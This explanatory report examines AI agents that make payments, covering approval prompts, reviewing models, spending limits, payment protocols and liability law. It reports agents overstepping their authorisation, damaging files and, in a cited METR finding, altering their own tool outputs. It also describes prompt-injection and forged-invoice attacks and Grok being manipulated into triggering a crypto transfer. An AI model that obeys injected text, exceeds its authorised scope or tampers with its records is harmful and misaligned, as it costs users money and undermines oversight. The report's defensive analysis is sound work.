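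A household's list of approved payees is a much narrower rule than any in the study. Yan suggests that software could help people create such rules by noticing when they repeatedly approve the same recipient and offering to make the approval permanent.

### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software and running commands on a developer's computer, accepted 93% of approval prompts according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude presented plans instead of single commands, users rejected 39% of them, so they do exercise judgement when they have something worth reading.

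Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI reports that the model that reviews actions for Codex, its coding agent, approves about 99% of what reaches it. Whether approval prompts protect users depends on what they do when a dangerous request appears among the harmless ones.

Anthropic studied approval prompts with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six commands that the model missed, so adding their review to the model's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

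Anthropic published these figures while making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users do. That may explain much of the low catch rate, but not why the rate fell during a session.

Other research also points to fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 agent users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, often because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.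 *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports from a preliminary study of 12 people that users were often unaware of lapses in their oversight. Yan's participants reported a high degree of control under all three designs, including the one that blocked least. A maker therefore can't show that its prompts work by asking customers whether they feel in control.

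Most of this evidence comes from developers, who may see dozens of prompts a day, whereas a household with a list of approved payees would see only a few a year. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) gives some reason to think rare prompts would work better. Participants browsed websites with manipulative designs, either alone or while supervising an agent. The supervisors almost always checked the agent's work when it asked them to, for example before it placed an order. They avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often than people browsing alone, and two less often. But they tended to look only at what the agent had chosen, and several never saw the alternatives. Someone who approves a payment may similarly check the details on the screen without considering what is missing.

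### Letting a second model decide

A reviewing model does not get tired, and developers can choose what it sees. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. An instruction hidden in an email therefore cannot reach the reviewer directly, and the agent's explanations cannot influence its decision.

The drawback is that the reviewer has no record of where a detail came from. In the household example, it would receive a request to pay the bills and a proposed payment of $140 to an account number. Nothing in that input would show whether the account number came from the March invoice or the new email, whereas CaMeL's labels record the source.

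Anthropic reported that an early version of the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as consent.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found much higher miss rates. They gave three coding agents vague requests, such as one to clear out old files that didn't say whose. The reviewing models approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. Stronger models did not reliably help, because in 132 of the 143 cases the agent had broken a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read.

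When Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. The agents also stopped proposing out-of-scope actions, with none in 384 new runs that included the extra sentence. The benchmark was deliberately ambiguous and included no attackers, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use or prompt injection.

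These miss rates are compatible with the 89% that auto mode caught in Anthropic's experiment, because Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas deleting a colleague's old file looks like deleting one's own. The payment to the plumber's new account is more like deleting the colleague's file, since nothing looks wrong unless the reviewer knows which accounts the householder has confirmed. The householder could add a rule such as "pay only accounts I have paid before", but the reviewer would also need the payment history, and with that history ordinary code could apply the rule more reliably than the reviewer.

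A reviewer may also approve a payment because it is small. Yang and colleagues found that Codex's reviewer sometimes gave an action a low rating for authorisation and approved it anyway, usually on the grounds that the effect was limited or reversible. A reviewer that did the same might approve a $140 payment.

Having a model review an agent's actions need not give the agent any new powers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex's version as a separate agent that approves or denies actions that cross a set boundary. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the existing limits on files and network access stay in place. Model review is a reasonable replacement for approval by a tired developer. Anthropic is extending it to most of its Claude apps, but still advises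 people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What the householder needs to see

A typical prompt might read, "Pay the plumber $140?" The householder remembers the plumber's visit, recognises the name and thinks the price is about right. All of that can be true even if the email requesting payment is forged and a thief has changed the account number. The householder is likely to approve the payment anyway, because the prompt doesn't show the account number and hardly anyone would remember the real one.

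A more useful prompt would say something like this:

> Pay $140 to an account you have never paid? The account number comes from an email received today. In March you paid this plumber at a different account. You may not be able to get the money back. It would be safer to call the plumber on the number from the March invoice before you approve.

Ordinary code could produce most of this by comparing the account number with past payments. The telephone number has to come from the old invoice because a thief could put a false one in the new email. The warning about getting the money back follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* recommends showing what the agent inspected, and warns that confirmations without such evidence become "blind approvals".

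The call protects the householder more than the approval click does, because without it neither the householder nor the agent can spot the forgery. But some people will approve without calling. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before many prompts had built up, so making prompts rare is not enough by itself.

It also matters which software writes the prompt. If the agent writes it and the email has deceived the agent, it may describe the payment as the plumber's usual bill. Kodathala and colleagues argue that trusted code should build the prompt from the actual payment, and that the approval should cover only that payment. They take the idea from European payment rules, which tie a customer's approval code to the amount and payee shown on the screen and make it invalid if either changes. The prompt for the plumber's bill would have to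 identify the payee by account number as well as by name, since the thief is using the plumber's name. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that a person can still approve a harmful action that the prompt describes truthfully.

Finally, the agent must not be able to give the approval itself. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that approval fails to limit an agent that can reach the channel the user approves through, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). The bills agent reads the householder's inbox, so the payment service should not accept an emailed reply or code as approval. It should send the request to an app on the householder's phone that the agent cannot operate.

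## How far can spending limits bound the loss?

If the householder taps "approve" without calling the plumber, a thief gets $140. But the card account has a $200 monthly limit, so the household cannot lose more than that in June, however many forgeries arrive. This cap on losses is the best argument for letting agents handle money. A maker who relies on it has to show that the customer could afford to lose the full monthly limit, but does not have to show that the model is never fooled.

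Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, calls the principle bounded autonomy. Its goal is to give software as much discretion as is safe, rather than as much as possible.

### Two wallets without limits

The clearest examples of agents without spending limits come from cryptocurrency. In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which controlled its own wallet and posted on X, tried to give a small sum to a stranger who had asked for money. It apparently got the quantity wrong and sent tokens worth about $450,000 at the market price. The recipient reportedly sold them for only about $40,000, because selling so many pushed the price down.

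Grok, xAI's chatbot, lost about $150,000 in a different way. Bankrbot is an automated service that makes cryptocurrency transfers when people request them on X. Somebody manipulated Grok into posting such a request, and Bankrbot sent tokens from a wallet linked to Grok's account. This was a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described, since the attacker had no authority over the wallet and used Grok's instead.

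One loss came from an error and the other from an attack, but a few lines of code in the software that sent the tokens would have limited both. A maximum of $200 a day would have cut either loss by more than 99%, regardless of the model's reasoning. The maximum would have to be in dollars, using a price that did not come from the model, because the price of a token can change tenfold and a limit on the number of tokens would not reliably limit the dollar loss.

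### Where each limit applies

Code outside the model has to enforce the spending limit, because a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions would not hold if the model were deceived. Preferably, another company runs that code, as the card issuer does for the household's account, so that a fault in the agent's software leaves the limit intact.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | What can still go wrong |
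|---|---|---|
| Maximum per payment | Card issuer, wallet or payment processor | Many small bad payments |
| Total budget for a period | Whoever keeps the running total | A thief takes the whole budget |
| Approved payees | Payment service | An approved payee overcharges, or the user approves a thief |
| Single-use card number | Card issuer | The one purchase is a mistake |
| Expiry time | Card issuer or payment processor | The bad payment happens before the deadline |
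| Delay before the money moves | Bank or wallet | Nobody checks during the delay |
| Signed mandate | Every company that checks the signature | The user signed something too broad |

Most of these appear in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work on AP2 now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for its standards for passwordless sign-in.

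A total budget is harder to enforce than a maximum per payment because someone has to keep a running total. Under the budget rule in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, a payment passes if its amount plus everything already spent does not exceed the maximum. The agent should not keep that total, because the agent itself may have gone wrong.

Separate budgets for each payee can also add up to more than the user expects. A household that allowed $200 a month for each of five payees would be risking $1,000 a month, and adding a sixth at the same limit would raise this to $1,200. Dakota, a payments company, lets customers add a payee to an agent's list only if the rule also limits the agent's total spending or number of payments. Dakota also counts payments that the agent has scheduled but not yet sent. Otherwise, an agent with a $200 limit could schedule a $150 payment for the end of June and pay the plumber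 $140 today, exceeding the limit by $90.

Mistakes about units are another danger. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, so 20000 means $200. Yet in its own examples, one such maximum is 100.50 and a total budget is 1000.00. A developer who took 20000 to mean dollars would raise the household's limit from $200 to $20,000.

A delay gives people time to notice a bad payment, whereas the other limits make the payment smaller. AP2 lets the user set an earliest date for a payment, which a household could use to hold the first payment to any new account for a day. The hold helps little unless the bank or the agent's maker also notifies the householder.

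### What the user signs

Card payments normally rest on the assumption that a person clicked "buy". When an agent clicks instead, the shop and the bank need other evidence that the customer wanted the purchase. AP2 provides this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the customer allowed. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

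If the user is present, the user approves the exact basket and price. If the user is away, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts a set of limits, such as which shops it may use and how much it may spend.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the limits to the user, who signs them.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the contents and the price.
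4. The agent signs a final mandate for that basket with its own key.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the user's limits and issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks the basket against the limits, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase.

AP2 includes a sample in which the user allows one payment of up to $200, to one shop, within one hour, and the agent signs a payment of $199. Someone who hijacked this agent could not have made it buy from another shop or after the hour was up.

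To guard against deception, the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker and requires deterministic code for every check. But one safeguard is a rule that the agent must not reuse a set of limits for a second purchase unless the first was rejected. A hijacked agent might break that rule, so the company issuing the payment tokens has to enforce it by keeping its own record.

The signature may also fail to prove that the user approved the purchase. AP2 allows a single company to fill every role, which would remove the separation of duties that the roles create. In one version of the scheme, the agent's provider signs with its own key instead of the user's. The signature then shows only that the provider vouched for the user's approval, and a customer who denies approving the purchase has to dispute it with the company that holds the evidence.

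AP2 suits shops better than tradespeople. The plumber emails invoices and has no system that signs baskets. According to its documentation, AP2 also starts with card payments, with instant bank transfers to follow. If the plumber did take cards, the forged email couldn't divert the payment, because the household would never handle an account number that a thief could replace. A business that changes banks gives the new details to its card processor, and its customers keep paying the same merchant.

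### How Mastercard, Visa and Stripe do it

Mastercard developed a related scheme with Google, *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), which was still a draft in the spring. The user signs either a final purchase or a set of limits for the agent. The signature on a final purchase lasts about 15 minutes. Limits for an agent acting alone last between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's signature on each purchase under them lasts about five minutes. A stolen purchase signature therefore soon becomes useless, but a hijacked agent could hold valid limits for as long as a month.

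Code can enforce limits on amount, payee and merchant, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only for information. One of Mastercard's examples is a request to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named tennis shop. An agent that bought a child's racket there for $290 might pass every automatic check on price and shop. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, promises an audit trail to help settle disputes "quickly and fairly", but the specification does not cover how to resolve them.

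Visa issues a payment token that only one agent can use. The user gives an instruction and confirms it with a passkey, a sign-in credential tied to the user's device. The agent then requests card details for a specific amount and merchant. Visa's system checks that this request matches the instruction, and later that the merchant's charge matches the request. The second check would catch a shop that tried to charge more than the agent had agreed to pay. Agents must also be registered so that Visa can verify their signatures before releasing card details.

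Stripe's wallet for agents, part of its Link payment service, relies more on the customer. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent requests an amount for a particular seller, and the customer has 30 minutes to approve it in Link's app or on its website. Link then issues a credential for that one purchase, such as a single-use card number. If postage raises the price, the customer has to approve again. Link can also set limits per transaction, per day and per 30 days, but any of these can be unlimited.

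Meta's Muse pays this way, and Stripe reports that users approve the total of every purchase in the chat. In October, *Data* (Konrad, 2026) reported that Link was handling payments for about 200 agents. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers still want the final click. Approving each purchase suits them. But it gives the bills agent little independence and brings back the weaknesses of approval prompts. The agent writes the explanation the customer reads, which must be at least 100 characters long. For an ordinary card form, the agent also supplies the seller's name, though with Stripe's newer types of token Link identifies the seller itself.

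How well a spending limit bounds the loss depends partly on who sets it. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a shared payment token that works with one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date. The agent sets the maximum to match the price, so a dishonest seller can't take more than the agent agreed to, but the limit doesn't stop the agent from agreeing to a bad purchase. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* describes Visa and Mastercard tokens that an agent can store once and use with many sellers, which makes their limits more important.

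The x402 protocol records the least about the user's wishes. Software uses it to pay for individual web requests, usually in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens designed to keep a steady value. The payment record shows which wallet paid whom and how much, but not whether the wallet's owner wanted the purchase. AP2's documentation includes sample code that adds signed mandates to x402 payments. An x402 payment stays settled even if the agent later corrects its mistake, so a low wallet balance may be the most dependable limit.

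### An illustrative estimate

Suppose a company runs bill-paying agents for one million customers. Each customer receives four hostile messages a year, each message has a 0.5% chance of success, and a successful attack takes the full $200. These figures are illustrative assumptions. The expected annual loss is 4 × 0.005 × $200 = $4 per customer, or $4 million across all customers.

About 20,000 attacks would succeed, so roughly one customer in 50 would lose $200 and the rest would lose nothing. If the attacks succeeded or failed independently, the total loss would have a standard deviation of about $28,000, so in 19 years out of 20 it would fall within $60,000 of $4 million. A company could refund every victim by adding $4 to its annual price.

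The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row of this table changes one of them:

| Change | Average loss per customer | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | $4 million |
| Success rate of 0.2% | $1.60 | $1.6 million |
| Success rate of 3.1% | $24.80 | $24.8 million |
| Monthly cap of $50 | $1.00 | $1 million |
| Every message succeeds, in four different months | $800.00 | $800 million |

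The rates of 0.2% and 3.1% are roughly those for single attacks on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the July benchmark. The last row shows that even an agent that obeyed every attacker would lose a customer at most $800 a year to four messages. This cap is the argument's strength, but its weakness is that few people would pay for such an agent.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, since all one million agents may run on the same model. If a thief found one attack that worked on all of them and sent it to everybody on the same day, the loss could reach $200 million, 50 times the ordinary annual total. A 2% chance of this each year would add $4 million to the expected annual loss. The company would also find it harder to budget for a $200 million loss once in 50 years than for $4 million every year.

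A cap on each customer's spending cannot stop a thief from stealing from thousands of households at once, because each theft can stay within the cap. The company needs a limit across all its customers, such as an automatic halt when payments to new accounts rise far above their usual level. Holding each customer's first payment to a new account for a day would give staff time to notice that thousands of households were paying the same account. The thief could spread the money over many accounts, but would then have to open and control them all. A list of confirmed payees would work even better, because the thief would also have to get each householder to approve a new account.

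### Is that more than card fraud?

Supporters of the bounded-risk argument often compare agents with payment cards, which remain popular despite fraud. In recent years the Nilson Report, a trade publication, has put worldwide card fraud at six to seven cents per $100 spent. The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority found a rate of about three cents per €100 for the first half of 2023.

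Comparing these figures with the $4 estimate requires an assumption about how much each agent spends. If the household's phone, water and plumbing bills come to $1,200 a year, a loss of $4 is 33 cents per $100, about five times the worldwide card rate. The two rates would be equal if about one hostile message in 1,000 succeeded, instead of one in 200. That success rate is within reach of the best results in the July benchmark, but attackers would probably send more than four messages a year if they found it profitable.

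The comparison is unfair to agents because card fraud rates count only the fraud that remains after banks have blocked suspicious payments, while the estimate for agents assumes no such blocking. It is also unfair to cards, because the industry took decades to build its fraud detection and refund rules, and an agent that pays by bank transfer or stablecoin may have neither. An agent that matched the card industry's fraud rate could therefore still be less safe for its user than a card.

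### Overpaying within the budget

A cap guards against a large loss, but an agent can also waste money in amounts too small for any cap to catch. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested this in November with 12 models on 80 payment tasks. The agents had to buy financial data from simulated sellers, stay within a budget and submit an expense report. They made real but tiny payments in a stablecoin through x402. Some sellers cheated by charging twice for the same item, quoting more than their listed price or delivering the wrong data.

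Nine of the 12 models fell for a trap at least once. The best three, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, each completed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of its requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine.

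Sonnet 5.5 also passed all 27 tasks that tested whether it could work within a budget, but only seven of the 26 with dishonest sellers. In one task with a budget of $0.024, it paid $0.001 a second time for a company filing and failed, having spent $0.013 in total. Opus 5.5 refused the second charge, bought the same filing from another seller for $0.010 and passed, having spent $0.022. Refusing the charge may still be the right policy even though Opus spent more, since a seller who gets away with a double charge will try it again. But both agents stayed within the budget, so a spending limit would not have blocked Sonnet's second payment.

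Repeat charges and inflated quotes made up 112 of the 141 successful traps. Ordinary code could catch most of these by checking receipts and list prices before each payment, as Chen and colleagues recommend. The same check would help the bills agent when a company sends a reminder for a bill the household has already paid.

On the benchmark, Chen and colleagues estimate that agents waste from $21.0 (Claude Fable 5.2) to $70.8 (GPT-6 Luna) of every $100 they spend. Most of this is not stolen money. The estimate assumes that half the spending goes on payment tasks and half on research questions, and it includes the cost of running the model as well as the price of the data. If a research answer earns 80% of the available marks, 20% of its cost counts as waste. Imperfect research answers account for $19.60 of Fable 5.2's $21.0. On the payment tasks, the whole cost of a task counts as waste if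 the agent makes a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent. The $21 per $100 therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the six or seven cents per $100 lost to card fraud.

Chen, Hsieh and Fu work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway that connected the agents to their models. The company benefits if more developers build agents that pay for things, and if they use its benchmark to choose models. It therefore has little reason to exaggerate how often agents fall for scams, but it may gain from making the differences between models look important. Each model attempted each task only once, with small budgets, so the order of the leading models is less reliable than the large gap between the best and the worst.

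### Harm that a spending cap does not cover

The household can lose more through the bills agent's access to the inbox than through its card. If an attacker gets the agent to forward a medical letter, the household cannot get its privacy back, and a spending limit doesn't help because no payment is involved. An attacker who uses password-reset emails to take over the household's main bank account can spend whatever is in it, because the $200 limit applies to a different account.

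An agent can also commit its user to future spending. A new phone contract might cost $60 in the first month, well within the cap, and $1,440 over two years. A single-use card number would block the second payment, but the household would probably still owe the money.

A low cap also creates a small risk. If the agent pays a thief $140 in June, only $60 of that month's allowance remains. Payment of a $70 water bill would then fail, and the household might have to pay a late fee or spend an afternoon on the phone. An attacker who only wanted to cause trouble could use up the allowance every month with false bills.

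Finally, a payment can satisfy every limit even if the user never wanted it, such as a $100 deposit to a plumber for an unrequested boiler service. The plumber is on the approved list, the amount is under the cap, and a signed mandate would show that the household allowed payments of this kind. In a dispute, that record could even count against the householder.

Some other harms can also be limited. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, describe a system in which an agent's provider makes specific promises and deposits money to back them. A promise might be that the agent will pay only approved merchants, send data only to listed recipients or delete nothing without permission. If a user reports a breach and an independent verifier confirms it from the agent's records, the user receives a fixed sum.

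In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when Hua and colleagues changed the agents' software to keep more structured records. Many of the missed violations depended on permissions that appeared only in conversation, where code could not easily check them. The fixed sum also may not match the harm. A provider can estimate in advance what a payment over the limit might cost, but it has no comparable way to put a price on a leaked medical letter.

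A household can reduce most of these risks by limiting what the agent reads as well as what it spends. If the phone company, the water company and the plumber send their bills to a separate email address, the agent needs no access to the main inbox. A forged invoice sent to the separate address could still cost the household up to $200, but the agent could not read the medical letters and password resets in the main inbox.

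## Who pays when an agent makes a bad payment?

A $200 limit caps the loss from a forged invoice, but the household, one of the two banks or the company that made the agent still has to bear that loss. A household might reasonably accept the risk only if its bank refunds bad payments.

Under payment law, liability usually depends first on whether the customer authorised the payment. When a thief uses a stolen card, the customer has not authorised the payment, and the bank normally has to refund the money. When customers send money themselves, they usually bear the loss, even if someone lied to them.

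The bills agent is hard to classify under this distinction because the householder deliberately gave it access and told it to pay bills, but never wanted to pay a thief. The bank would also struggle to classify the payment. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

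### The United States

Regulation E covers electronic payments from American bank accounts and prepaid cards. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of noticing the theft can lose at most $50. This limit applies only to unauthorised transfers, meaning those that someone else makes without actual authority from the customer and that bring the customer no benefit.

The regulation excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave the card or password to, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. The official commentary applies the exclusion even when that person goes beyond what the customer allowed. Someone who lends a relative a debit card for groceries therefore bears the loss if the relative buys a television.

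An agent that pays a deposit for an unrequested boiler service looks much like that relative. But a "person" in Regulation E is a human being or an organisation, not a program, so there are at least three ways to apply the rule to the forged plumber's invoice:

- The agent is only a tool, like a banking app. The householder made the payment and bears the loss.
- The company that runs the agent is a person to whom the householder gave access. The exclusion applies, and the householder again bears the loss.
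- The thief initiated the payment by deceiving the agent. The householder never gave the thief access, so the payment is unauthorised and the bank has to refund it.

The third reading is most plausible when a hidden command takes over the agent, because the agent is then doing the thief's task instead of the householder's. It is less plausible when the email only supplies a false account number, because the agent was still doing the householder's task, though badly.

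The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents US retail banks, warns that the limit on customers' liability may not apply when agents are involved, because the customer has given the agent the means of payment. That reading benefits banks, but it follows the regulation's wording fairly closely. The American Banker opinion article *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* also suggests that banks may not be liable for an authorised agent's errors, which could leave customers unprotected. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* think agents could raise questions about how far consumer protection law extends and lead to litigation.

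Several banks have tried to settle this in their terms. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* says that from 24 November 2026 the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that those three banks have also warned that customers could be liable for agents' mistakes. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that banks were leaving customers responsible even if somebody hacked the agent. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026) notes that some of these banks are building their own AI assistants.

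Such terms have less legal force than they appear to. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, forbids agreements in which customers waive the rights it gives them, and it requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. If the third reading is correct, the bank must refund the household's $140 whatever the terms say. Under either of the other readings, the terms mostly repeat the law. They could still have a large effect in practice, because few people will go to court over $140.

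State and federal authorities have responded differently. In December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers who use agents, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reported in September that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

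### Britain

Which?'s *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund* explains that British banks must quickly refund unauthorised card payments unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Since October 2024 they have also had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a thief tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The rules cover up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, and it can deduct up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable.

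A forged invoice is a standard case of this fraud. Suppose the plumber's bill is £140 and the householder approves it in a banking app without calling the plumber. Unless the bank can show that the householder was grossly negligent, it has to refund at least £40, or the full £140 if it waives the £100 deduction. The deduction matters little to someone who has lost £10,000, but it could take away most of the refund on the small bills that people are most likely to give an agent.

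The outcome is less clear if the agent pays unattended. The rules protect a consumer whom a thief has deceived, but here the agent paid the forged invoice without the householder seeing it. A bank could argue that the householder authorised the payment by setting up the agent but was not deceived, so neither kind of refund applies. That would be perverse, since a householder who approved the invoice in person would be better protected than one who never saw it. A court or ombudsman might well reject the argument, but the rules were written for people who make payments themselves.

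The push payment rules cover bank transfers but not cards, so an agent that can choose between the two also determines which legal protections its user has.

### The European Union

EU law puts more weight on preventing bad payments. The second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. Customers must confirm their identity with two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The same rules tie the customer's approval to the amount and payee, a requirement that Kodathala and colleagues borrowed for their prompts.

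Banks may skip the check for payees on a list the customer has already confirmed. This closely resembles the household's list of approved payees, so a transfer to the plumber's new account, which isn't on the list, would normally wait for the householder to approve it. A bank may also skip the check for some payments it considers low-risk, but if one turns out to be unauthorised, the bank bears the loss unless the customer acted fraudulently.

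But if the householder approves the forged invoice, the payment is authorised and the directive gives no right to a refund. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 to require refunds when a fraudster poses as the customer's bank. That rule would not help a customer deceived by someone posing as a plumber.

A newer rule might catch the forgery. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account before the customer approves a transfer. The thief's account is probably not in the plumber's name, so the check would reveal a mismatch that neither the agent nor the householder could find from the email. But the householder has to see the warning, because an agent that has already accepted the story about a change of bank may also accept an explanation for the different name.

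In Britain and the EU, a payment counts as authorised if the customer consented in the way agreed with the bank. Terms like Wells Fargo's could therefore have more effect there than in the United States, because they could help define consent.

### The six banks' warning

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, New Zealand's ASB and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia published a joint report on shopping agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), the banks said customers were enthusiastic about the technology but that it was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Customers worried that an agent would buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose their money to fraud, and did not know who would help them if any of these happened.

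The six banks singled out agents that ask for a customer's card details and type them into websites. Once a card number is in an agent's context, a prompt injection could extract it. The practice also makes fraud checks harder. Speakers quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said that banks had built their fraud and identity defences for people, not for agents using a customer's credentials. The six banks also warned that agents could steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections.

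They plan to discuss several proposals with policymakers:

- companies should disclose when an AI agent is involved in a transaction
- agents' decisions should be more transparent
- customers' data should have better safeguards
- customers and merchants should be free to choose which AI shopping services they use, and different systems should work together

Disclosure would help most with fraud, because a bank that knows an agent is paying can apply different checks. But none of these proposals would decide who pays for a mistake, which is what the customers asked.

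The banks also have a commercial reason to be wary. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reported that US lenders had told regulators agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would benefit customers but cost the banks money. The banks' financial interest does not make the warning about card details wrong, but it is a reason to judge restrictions on agents by the fraud they would prevent.

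### What payment networks and agent makers offer

Payment networks had acknowledged much of this before the six banks wrote. Visa's *Agentic Commerce Threat Landscape* (2025) reported that posts mentioning "AI Agent" in underground forums had risen by more than 450% in six months. This is weak evidence of fraud, because almost everyone was talking more about agents that year. The trade magazine The Green Sheet reported that Mastercard's Fourez had asked how merchants could tell a legitimate agent from a malicious bot and know that the customer had authorised the agent.

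The networks have responded mainly with technical measures, registering agents and recording the customer's permission in signed mandates. According to AP2's designers, an open protocol would let companies share more information about each transaction than they can now. That would meet the banks' request for disclosure, at least for agents that use the protocol. A mandate could also show whether a payment to the plumber's new account exceeded what the householder had signed. But a mandate only supplies evidence, and there still needs to be a rule for who pays when the evidence shows a mistake.

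Agent makers have stated their position mostly in contracts. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap each company's liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a small firm that paid $30 a month for an agent could recover at most $360, no matter how large an invoice the agent had wrongly paid.

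### Insurance that checks the agent's records

Under the insurance scheme that Hua and colleagues proposed in October 2026, users would not have to rely on the provider's goodwill, because a deposit backs its promises. A claim is settled like this:

1. Before anyone uses the agent, the provider writes each promise as code. A public blockchain stores the amount of compensation and a digital fingerprint of the promise, so the provider cannot quietly change either.
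2. Software around the agent records every tool call, its inputs, its result and any approval by the user. After each entry, it sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record so far.
3. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and puts down a bond, which discourages baseless claims.
4. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. The verifier compares it with the fingerprints and runs the code.
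5. If the code finds a breach, or if the record is missing or altered, the user receives the compensation and the bond back. Otherwise the provider keeps the bond.

The fingerprints matter because the provider normally holds the evidence against itself, and agents can tamper with that evidence. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by the research group METR into agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, the agents had altered what their tools returned.

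Suppose the bills agent's provider has promised that the agent will pay only listed accounts unless the householder approves an exception. If the agent pays the thief's account without asking, the record shows a breach and the household gets its money back within days. If the householder tapped "approve" for that exact payment, the record shows it and the claim fails.

The scheme cannot be used to determine whether an invoice was genuine, because the agent's record contains the same email either way. Hua and colleagues limit it to objective rules, which code can check, and leave out subjective ones such as never sending money to people the user dislikes. The rule "Pay only what the household owes" would also need a human judge. Even with objective rules, the verifier reported violations in 6.7% of the test runs that had none, so a provider would sometimes pay undeserved claims.

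A user could also cheat by sending a forged invoice to their own agent, letting it pay a friend and then claiming the compensation. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises whatever it reads. A provider's best protection is to enforce the promise in code before any money moves. The insurance then mostly covers bugs in that code.

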